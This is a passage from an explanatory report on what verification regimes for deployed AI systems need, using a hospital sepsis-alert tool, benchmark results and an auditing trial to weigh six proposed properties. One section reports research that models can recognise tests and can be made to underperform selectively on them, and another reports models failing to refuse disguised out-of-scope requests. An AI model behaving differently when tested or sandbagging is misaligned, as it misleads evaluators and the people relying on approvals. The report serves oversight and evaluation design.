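# What a verification regime for deployed AI systems needs in order to catch real failures

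## What a verification regime is and what it is meant to catch

A verification regime is the set of rules, checks and institutions that determine whether an organisation may use an AI system for a stated purpose, and for how long. Parts of such regimes already exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI-enabled medical devices for sale, New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. There is much less agreement on which parts a regime needs to reliably catch systems that do harm in use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-part answer.

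### A sepsis alert that passed its test

Sepsis is a life-threatening disorder in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals have good reason to want early warning. One of the most widely installed warning systems comes from Epic, which sells electronic health records. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, and independent evaluators found that it performed poorly. The second, released in November 2022, is an ensemble of decision trees that trains on local data. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication records and nurses' chart entries.

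Suppose a hospital buys the second version because it tested well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* analysed 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and found an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.82 and 0.92. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The study also found large differences between institutions, a heavy load of alerts, and a low positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. A model can have a good AUC even when most of its alerts are wrong. If 50 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and the tool flags 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else, staff receive 230 alerts, of which 40 are correct. The researchers advised hospitals to validate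 the model locally and noted that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

The purchase can still go wrong in several ways. The hospital might use the tool somewhere nobody tested it, such as the emergency department after a trial on the general wards. Even moving the tool to a different hospital can change how well it works. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of Epic's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The good test might also be the vendor's own, with nobody outside the company able to repeat it. Or performance might decline after launch. Nurses' chart entries are among the inputs, so a new charting template could shift the scores even if nobody changes the model.

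The remaining problems have little to do with accuracy. In an invented but plausible example, a patient with a low score waits too long for antibiotics and dies. The vendor blames the alert threshold that the hospital chose, and the hospital blames the model. The family never learn that there was a score, so they cannot ask for it to be reviewed. Eight months later, a quality committee counts the missed cases and is unhappy with the number, but the tool stays on because nobody agreed beforehand what number would justify turning it off or who could do so.

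A stricter test before purchase might have shown that the department was unsuitable or that the vendor's figures were flattering, but it could have done nothing about the charting template, the family or the missing off switch.

### What a system can do, and what someone may do with it

The hospital in this example is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own work. The developer is the organisation that built the system. In EU law, the provider is the party that places it on the market. A deployment is much narrower than a product. It is one AI system, in one configuration, that one organisation uses for a stated purpose on a stated population. By this definition, Epic's model is hundreds of deployments, and because the second version is trained locally, two hospitals that both run "version 2" may run different models.

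The definition matters because capability is different from permission. Tests measure capability, which is what a system can do. An institution grants permission to somebody for a particular purpose, and can take it back. Konrad and colleagues give the example of a single base model that is acceptable for low-stakes drafting but off limits for autonomous diagnosis. In their scheme, a deployment with all six properties has earned only consideration, and the institution in charge may still refuse it.

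The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in 2024 that those who release AI systems should prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. The NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) treats certification as a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. Licensing makes that certification compulsory before release. The agency thought it impractical to license everything because so many products will contain some AI, and it noted the concern that licences protect companies already in the market. The NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports complaints that compulsory audits are expensive and that auditors have few accepted standards to work from. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the price of an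 audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and another commenter replied that this is small next to the cost of development.

That reply helps a large developer more than it helps a hospital. If approval attaches to each deployment, a hospital with forty consequential AI tools needs forty approvals, and it has no development budget. Konrad and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their proposal.

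### Six problems and six properties

*The Open-Box Fallacy* is a position paper of May 2026, mostly by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark. It argues against requiring regulators to understand a model's internal workings before they allow its use in medicine, credit, hiring or criminal justice. Its own proposal, which doesn't depend on that argument, is to start from the ways deployments go wrong and require one property to address each. The first two columns below come from the paper, lightly reworded, and the third applies each property to the sepsis tool.

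| Deployment problem | Property required | For the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capability varies across nearby tasks | Approval for a specific use | A document that names the wards, patients and alert threshold |
| Self-reported evidence may be incomplete or conflicted | Independent checks | A test whose result the vendor cannot determine |
| Performance can change after release | Monitoring | Regular counts of missed cases and false alerts |
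| Harm requires a responsible actor | Accountability | A named party that answers for the tool's use |
| Affected people detect errors that evaluators miss | Contestability | A way for patients or families to obtain reasons and a review |
| New evidence should change a deployment's status | Revocation | An agreed threshold for switching off, and someone with the power to act on it |

Konrad and colleagues hold that strength on one property cannot make up for the absence of another, so that a single gap blocks approval.

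They describe the six problems as documented failures, which is more accurate for some rows than for others. For uneven capability, they cite a field experiment. For change after release, they rely largely on a count of how few FDA device files contain a monitoring study, which shows that few manufacturers planned to look for a drop in performance but not that one occurred. They base the need for a responsible actor on a comparison with human experts. Their claim that affected people notice what evaluators miss is plausible, but they give no case in which this happened. "New evidence should change a deployment's status" is a norm, and the passage supporting it gives no example of a failing system that kept running because nobody had set a trigger for stopping it.

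The paper argues for its list of six properties but does not test it. It does not compare regimes that have all six with regimes that have four to see which catch more failures. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that Verification Coverage, the metric they build on the list, is not a validated score, and they label their own grading of existing regimes illustrative. The list could still be right, but it could also be too long or missing something.

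### Three kinds of check

The meaning of "independently checkable" depends on what counts as a check, and Konrad and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A formal check settles a question with certainty within a closed system of rules. Their examples include proof assistants (programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof), type checkers and the rules of a game. An empirical check uses observations to give a probabilistic answer, as clinical trials, crash statistics and field monitoring do. They also count software test suites as empirical, because even a very large set of tests leaves cases out. An institutional check, which they call "social-normative", is a review by people with authority over the decision. It suits questions of rights and legitimacy, such as those in credit, hiring or sentencing.

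All of them are useful for the sepsis tool. A formal check could prove that the alert fires whenever the score crosses the threshold, but establishing whether the patient has sepsis takes observation. That observation is less exact than an AUC given to two decimal places suggests, because doctors use more than one definition of sepsis, and Epic's second version targets one of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluators also score the model once per patient, although it issues predictions throughout the stay. A review board would have to judge whether the hospital treated a patient fairly after a low score, which an AUC does not measure.

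For some uses, none of these checks is available. In those cases, Konrad and colleagues would prohibit autonomous use with serious consequences and allow the system only to support a named person who is accountable for the decision. This is a sensible default, but it mostly shifts responsibility to that person, and the output they receive is still unchecked.

### The surgeon's licence

The six properties are based on a comparison with how societies license experts. A surgeon trains, sits examinations, practises under supervision and joins a register. Afterwards the hospital monitors her results, patients can complain or sue, and a board can take her licence away. Konrad and colleagues write that authorising her "does not require a theory of her cognition". Examiners may ask her how a disease works, but they approve her performance within a role. The comparison is with the institutions around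 the surgeon, and Konrad and colleagues do not treat the model as a kind of person.

The comparison with human experts shows that demanding full understanding would set a standard those experts have never had to meet. It is weaker evidence that the six properties catch failures. Societies license surgeons in this way, but the paper gives no figures on how many bad surgeons this stops.

Software also differs from a surgeon in some important ways. A surgeon is one person whose skills change slowly, so if they decline, the harm is limited to her own operating theatre and colleagues have months or years to notice. A developer can copy a model into hundreds of hospitals and alter every copy overnight, so a bad change does harm in all of them before any committee meets. Epic's switch from a fixed regression to locally trained trees was publicly announced, but it was a change this large. A hospital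 that had carefully approved the first version would have learned almost nothing about the second. We can probably also learn more from examining people, since someone who is good at one task tends to be good at related ones, whereas a model may do well at one task and badly at a similar one. Finally, a surgeon can lose her career, but withdrawing a model's approval penalizes no one unless the rules make a company or an official bear the loss.

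Konrad and colleagues address the copying by treating each use of a model in a consequential workflow as its own deployment, with a "deployer of record", a named party that carries the duties. This works reasonably well for many copies of one model but less well for overnight change, because a deployer can only re-examine a change that it knows about. A regime for AI systems needs proof that the system in use is the one that was examined, which no row of the table plainly requires. Surgical boards have never needed such proof about surgeons.

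### The law so far

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, and places CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking and safety components of products such as surgical robots in the high-risk level below. Most other systems fall into the two lower levels, which carry light duties or none. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system that reaches the market before its date is exempt unless its design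 later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The United States relies on sector regulators and on state and city law. According to the survey by Konrad and colleagues, one test in FDA guidance is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Credit law requires reasons for a refusal, New York City requires its bias audit, and the federal road-safety agency collects crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles. Each of these provides some of the six properties but is weak on others.

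The rules for a sepsis tool sold in Europe are still changing. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by a notified body (an outside organisation that certifies products under EU law). The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in late November 2026. Under that draft, Legal 500 reports, a supplier could not avoid the high-risk class merely because a human takes part in the decision. The Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend the list of product laws through which the AI Act applies to medical devices. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that the AI Act and device law duplicate, according to Calea Europeană's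 *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee also wants to allow certain device updates without a full repeat of the assessment. The committee's proposals are not yet law, but if adopted, they would let some tools change after approval with less outside scrutiny than they get now.

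## Approving a specific use instead of a model

Konrad and colleagues want approval to cover a specific use because a model, unlike most people, may do well at one task and badly at a similar one. We know from long experience which human skills go together, but we have much less experience with AI models. The similarity a person sees between two tasks may have little to do with what makes either one hard for a model.

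In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the difficulty is that users must infer where a model is reliable. A model may answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Even a model with very good average accuracy can be hard to use well, because the user cannot tell where its weak spots are. The paper is theoretical, so the number of weak spots in a real system would have to be measured.

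### The consultants' experiment

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in prompting. About half of them worked on a new product for a footwear company, completing eighteen small tasks that included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing promotional text. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of three clothing brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The researchers designed this second assignment so that the spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes held details that changed the answer.

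In the 2023 working paper, consultants who used GPT-4 on the footwear job completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. GPT-4 hurt accuracy on the business case, where 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, against about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also had the training. Pooling the two AI groups gives the 19-point fall that Konrad and colleagues cite. The training does not seem to have helped. Graders also tended to prefer the write-ups of consultants who had used AI, even when the answers were wrong, so a manager who relies on reading the output to catch errors may miss them.

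The result is narrower than its fame suggests. The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so they showed that such tasks exist within an ordinary consulting job, but not how common they are. They also measured people working with a model, and some of the loss may have come from consultants relaxing their own judgement once they had a fluent answer. Consultants do both of the assignments tested, but the two were different enough that anyone drafting an approval could easily have listed them separately. GPT-4 is also old. OpenAI released it in March 2023, three years before *Organization Science* formally published the study in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026).

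### Newer models

It is hard to establish whether current models are as uneven, because most benchmarks report one number, and a low number may only mean that the tasks are hard. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), for instance, tested 20 model configurations on professional spreadsheet workbooks, and the best of them, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. It also scored 28 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this weakness is shrinking quickly. An approving body needs a comparison between tasks that it might otherwise have grouped together.

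In data work, the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of turning questions into database queries, has risen from 23.8% at its release to 96.7%. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a fuller version of the job. In a simulated food-delivery company with 235 tables of records, the models had to find the relevant figures and then act on them, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or forecasting next month's costs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks, and the models often analysed the wrong quantity. A company that approved a model for this fuller job based on the Spider 2.0-Snow score would have made a serious mistake. But some of the gap between the scores is probably spurious. The two scores may belong to different systems, an earlier audit found errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow's released answer keys, and the *Argo-Bench*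 researchers work for a vendor, TextQL.

Image reading is a cleaner case because the comparison can stay within one generation of models. Leading models score near the maximum on several widely used image benchmarks. For *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 17 types of task that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting separate fields in an aerial photograph. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items and scored zero on 11 of the 17 types, while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5, which then topped most reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved 24.7% to 50.6%. Both developers have since released newer models, and Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that a single glance would not be enough. But they also liken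 one of the tasks to comparing heart traces, and a hospital that had seen only the older benchmark scores would have had little warning of these failures.

The practical difficulty in drafting an approval is deciding where one task ends and another begins. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases. Scores varied far more between disciplines than between numerical and non-numerical questions, or between subjective and objective ones. This suggests dividing an authorised use by subject before dividing it by type of question. However, all three models did worst in roughly the same disciplines, so some of the variation may come from the questions and their marking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit but met every marking criterion on only 49.6% of questions.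 An approval should cite the first figure if somebody will complete the answers before anyone relies on them, and the second if not.

Even a single task can be too broad a unit for approval, because a model may succeed on one run and fail on another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of its engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15. Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most from run to run on the same task, but its overall benchmark score was the most stable because the variation averaged out across tasks. A buyer who compared only the stability of overall scores would have wrongly judged it the most dependable model.

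### What a good average can hide

The same averaging can hide a whole category of failures. Suppose that a hospital tests an assistant on twenty types of task, with fifty tests of each. Nineteen types score 100%. The twentieth, say adjusting drug doses for patients with kidney disease, scores 20%. That makes 960 correct answers out of 1,000, an average of 96%, which would look fine in a procurement file. But the average gives each type a weight of 5%, only because the hospital happened to write the same number of tests for each. If dose adjustments make up 30% of real use, accuracy is

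0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 20% = 76%

and about one answer in four is wrong instead of one in twenty-five.

Accuracy in use is the average of the accuracy on each type, weighted by that type's share of the work. In this example, every percentage point of use that shifts to dose adjustments lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. The hospital can calculate this only if it has a separate score for each type and an estimate of the mix, which may change after approval. Alternatively, it could exclude dose adjustments. Based on the test results, accuracy on the remaining work would be 100%, and pharmacists would keep doing the dose adjustments, which make up 30% of the work.

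That 100% does not rule out a failure rate of several percent. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of the tasks of some type, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. A system that fails 5.8% of the time therefore has a 5% chance of passing all fifty tests, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 6% at the conventional 95% confidence level. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this limit.) If staff give the assistant 10,000 tasks of one type in a year, a 6% failure rate means 600 wrong answers. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The hospital also has nineteen perfect scores, and a standard correction for making nineteen claims at once raises the limit for each type to about 11%.

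All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of the real tasks. Fifty rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to fifty. The arithmetic also applies to successes, so the image-reading results call for caution. Zhang and colleagues used five items per type, and a score of zero out of five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. The total of nine out of 85 is much stronger evidence that the model is weak overall than a zero on one type is that the model is weak on that type.

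Narrow task types expose weak spots that broad ones conceal, but they leave fewer tests for each type. If the same 1,000 tests are spread over a hundred types, each type gets ten, and a perfect score on ten tests rules out only failure rates above 26%. A regime that grants narrow approvals has to run more tests or accept knowing less about each use it approves.

### Writing down the authorised use

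In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say that a record of approval should identify the version of the system and its main components, the permitted and excluded uses, the operating environment, the users and the people affected, and who has authority to decide. It should also list the data and outside tools that influence the result, and anything the reviewers did not examine. They add that a finding should not carry over automatically to another workflow, group of customers or jurisdiction, because performance and risk can change with the setting.

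For the sepsis alert, an invented approval might look like this.

| Part of the approval | What it might contain | How the hospital could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompting a nurse to assess a patient for sepsis | The alert opens an assessment form and has no access to drug orders |
| Population | Adult inpatients | The software takes the patient's age from the record and scores nobody under 18 |
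| Conditions | Four named wards, the alert threshold that the hospital tested, and a nurse free to respond within 30 minutes | Ward codes and a locked setting cover the first two; a manager has to check staffing |
| Exclusions | The emergency department, maternity, and patients already on treatment for sepsis | Location and treatment records suppress the score |
| Outside these limits | No score, and a visible notice that the tool does not cover this patient | Staff test the notice before launch, including with patients who change wards |

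The last row is probably the easiest to forget. If the alert stops without explanation when a patient moves to an excluded ward, a nurse may mistake the silence for a low score. The fallback needs as much thought as the approved use, because someone still has to look for sepsis in the patients the tool does not cover.

Most of these limits are enforceable because they depend on facts the hospital's software already holds. Tools that accept free text are much harder to confine. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about system configuration. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, its answer could breach regulatory limits or professional norms even if it is medically correct.

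The hospital can instruct the model to refuse requests outside its approved use, but the model may not comply. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested such instructions on 20 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are available to download, by setting up each model as 21 different single-purpose agents. The models frequently failed to refuse out-of-scope requests that the testers had disguised. Newer models may well do better, but they can still fail, and after fifty correct refusals in a row the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, just as it could after fifty correct answers. The hospital can rely much less on refusals where it can remove the capability instead, by replacing the text box with a menu or cutting off access to patient records.

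### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Two older fields already approve specific uses, and they differ most in how they treat uses outside the approval. Under US device law, a manufacturer declares a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, and its indications for use, which name the condition and the patients. The FDA judges the evidence against that declaration, and a manufacturer that wants to market the device for a different purpose generally has to go back to the agency. Doctors have more freedom because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor may lawfully use an authorised device on a patient outside its indications.

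The equivalent for an automated vehicle is its operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. These can include types of road, geographical areas, weather and times of day. Under SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, a Level 3 system asks a human to take over when the vehicle is about to leave the domain. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition, such as a stop at the roadside, even if nobody responds. The vehicle can detect many of these limits with a map and sensors, so it can enforce the restriction itself.

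A limit that exists only on paper is much weaker. In 2016 a Tesla driver using the Autopilot driver-assistance system died in Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Tesla had not designed the system for that kind of road, and that the car did not prevent him from using it there. In 2017 the board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

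Konrad and colleagues give medicine their top grade for approval by use, and autonomous systems a middling one. This is fair as a judgment of what the law requires somebody to declare, but the better automated vehicles are probably ahead in keeping actual use within the declared limits. The sepsis alert could enforce its limits too, because software can check ward and age. A chat assistant can detect that a question about settings has turned into a question about treatment only by using another piece of software, which will sometimes be wrong.

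### Measuring how much use stays in scope

If nothing physically keeps people within the declared scope, the deployer can at least count how often they go outside it. Konrad and colleagues propose a measure called Domain Coverage, which is the share of logged queries that fall inside that scope. If 9,400 of a month's 10,000 queries concern approved tasks, the figure is 94%. Their scheme records each of the six components as present or absent, so somebody has to choose a pass mark, and the paper does not give one.

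Classifying the queries is itself difficult. The deployer holds the logs but has an interest in reporting high coverage, an outside reviewer needs access to records that may contain patients' details, and at any substantial volume software will do most of the sorting. Even a small error rate can then distort the reported coverage. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 queries are out of scope, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It will catch 190 of them and wrongly flag 490 of the other 9,800, so it will report coverage of 93.2% instead of the true 98%. A reviewer can correct for this by checking a random sample by hand, as long as people agree on what the scope includes. Disguised requests like those that got past the models in *OffTopicEval* may also get past the classifier.

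A deployer can also raise coverage by declaring a wider scope, without changing how the hospital uses the assistant. An assistant approved for "clinical questions" will have coverage near 100%, with dose adjustments included. Coverage is therefore useful only if another rule limits how broad a task may be. A workable rule might be to split a task whenever its parts fail at clearly different rates or would do clearly different harm when they fail. This requires enough tests to detect the difference, so it is subject to the trade-off described above, and people will have to settle some of the boundaries by judgement.

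The log includes out-of-scope requests that the system correctly refused, so a well-guarded deployment could score worse than one whose users never try anything unusual. Counting only the queries that the system answered would fix this. A plain share also gives every query equal weight, so a hundred questions about the canteen menu count as much as a hundred about insulin. Reporting the share of each task type alongside its test score would be more useful, since anyone could then repeat the calculation that turned 96% into 76%.

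### General-purpose systems

The argument so far assumes that a system has a use somebody can write down. Critics object that general-purpose AI does not, because the same assistant may summarise a meeting, translate a letter and interpret a blood test. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for general purposes does not entitle anyone to deploy it for all of them. They count each consequential use as a separate deployment, so distributing a model widely only increases the number of deployments that need approval. The section on responsibility covers the duties of those who build on open models.

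The reply is convincing when a company builds a product. Turning a general model into a tool for screening job applicants is an identifiable decision, and a regulator can require approval at that point. Kalkar and colleagues similarly note that one model may both screen applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. The reply is less convincing when the user chooses the task. If a manager pastes forty CVs into the email assistant and asks for the best five, the assistant is now screening applicants, although the company has not built or signed anything. Approval by use can still forbid this, but preventing it takes either the kind of technical limit that is hardest to impose on free text, or staff rules and a later review of the logs. The objection does not defeat approval by use, but it shows that such approval is weakest for a general assistant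 open to all staff.

Approving each use separately also requires many approvals. If a thousand hospitals each had forty consequential tools, there would be 40,000 deployments to review. At ten working days per review, the first round would occupy about 1,800 reviewers for a year. These figures are invented but not extreme, and they leave out repeat reviews. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators reassess a deployment whenever it moves to a new version of the underlying model.

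A regime can reduce the reviewing work by exempting uses where little can go wrong. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomous the system is, and whether existing oversight can assess it. Sharing evidence between hospitals would save more work. If those thousand hospitals buy from the same 200 products, one ten-day review per product and a one-day local check per deployment would take 42,000 working days, or about 190 reviewers. The local check has to actually test the product, because outside evaluations of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from worse than chance to fairly good. But a one-day check would leave hospitals relying heavily on the shared review, and most of the evidence for that review is likely to come from the developer.

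## Checking evidence supplied by the developer

A developer usually knows more about its product than its customers do, so a regime that ignored the developer's evidence would lose most of the available information. But that evidence can mislead a customer, such as a hospital, if the developer leaves out bad results, the person who checks the results has a reason to please the developer, or the system behaves differently during testing.

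### Leaving out the bad results

A developer can report selectively without saying anything false. As the last section showed, a system that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of passing fifty tests in a row. If the developer runs twenty batches of fifty tests, the chance that at least one batch is perfect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer can then truthfully advertise a perfect score on fifty tests. A hospital that saw all twenty batches would see about 58 failures in a thousand tests.

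In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI. They note that public information seldom reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

Even an official auditor can struggle to get records. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on outside developers at FAST Enterprises to retrieve data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, which delayed later audits. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything, because the organisation that uses a system often does not hold the evidence about it.

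Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write down the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed before testing begins, and justify any later change. They would also treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding records. Both rules take little effort and would probably help a good deal. But a plan only applies to tests run after it is written. To check the developer's earlier results, the evaluator needs either the complete records or the time to run new tests.

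### The auditors of Gujarat

An outside auditor achieves little if the company can pick a lenient one. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the trial hired and paid private audit firms, whose staff visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state pollution board. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently skipping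 some of the measurements, since plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
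| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Staff from independent engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeats |

The researchers also sent the college staff to a sample of plants under the usual rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Reporting also improved within audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time, so better auditors don't explain the change.

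A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The drop probably depended on the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could have their electricity cut off. Honest audits of AI systems might change very little if nobody has the power to act on them.

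Because the trial changed four things at once, it cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues offer non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

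Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for some AI systems. Two engineers can sample the same chimney in the same way, so a large gap between their readings suggests that somebody made a mistake. A second team could check the sepsis alert in much the same way, by recounting missed cases from the same patient records. But two evaluators of a general assistant might reasonably ask it different questions and get different scores, so a repeat would be informative only if they had first agreed on a method.

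### Systems that recognise a test

Plant managers in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance and could have switched on the pollution controls just for the day. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the repeat visits were unannounced. AI testing has a similar problem even if nobody at the developer cheats, because the model may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected transcripts of evaluations and real deployments, and measured how well models could tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, against 0.92 for people, according to Konrad and colleagues. That model is now old, and there is little reason to expect more capable ones to be worse at this, but we cannot infer from its score how much better they are.

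A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Van der Weij and colleagues, cited by Konrad and colleagues, found that people can prompt or train language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common in products on sale.

A model can detect an independent evaluator's test as easily as the developer's, so independent evaluation does not solve the problem. Testing the model unannounced on real cases would help, because there would be no artificial cases for it to detect. A hospital, for example, could run the tool on live records for a month while hiding its output from staff, and then score a random sample of the results. This takes longer than a benchmark, requires access to patient data, and cannot show how staff would respond to the output.

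### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that the usual description of an auditor as either independent or not is too crude, especially now that organisations use AI agents to audit other AI agents. They grade three things separately, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the system | Who could alter the records unnoticed |
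|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator, the host or the provider, because the provider controls the logs |
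| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools; at most a shared cloud | The provider, but only by inventing records before an outside witness logs them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

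The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 if it relies on the audited company's own model and the system's own account of its actions. If a vendor refuses to reveal which model its product runs on, the technology grade cannot exceed 1.

On the table's scale, the usual rules in the Gujarat trial would score 2 for control, since the auditors were separate firms that the plants paid, and 29% of audits still contained a false report of compliance. The new rules raised control to about a 3. That improvement came from a package that also included repeat checks, but it suggests that requiring only "a separate organisation" leaves much of the problem in place.

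Records can earn a high grade and still be reported selectively. A vendor could keep signed, witnessed logs of all its tests and show an auditor only the batch that went well. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. They describe a register of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Nobody had tampered with those readings, but it would have been wrong to treat them as complete pages.

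### When nine reviewers count as two

The technology grade matters because extra reviewers help only if they miss different things. Suppose *n* reviewers look for a fault and each misses it with probability *p*. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If the misses of any two reviewers have correlation *r*, their covariance is *rp*(1 − *p*).

The variance of the average result is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

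variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With *m* fully independent reviewers, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

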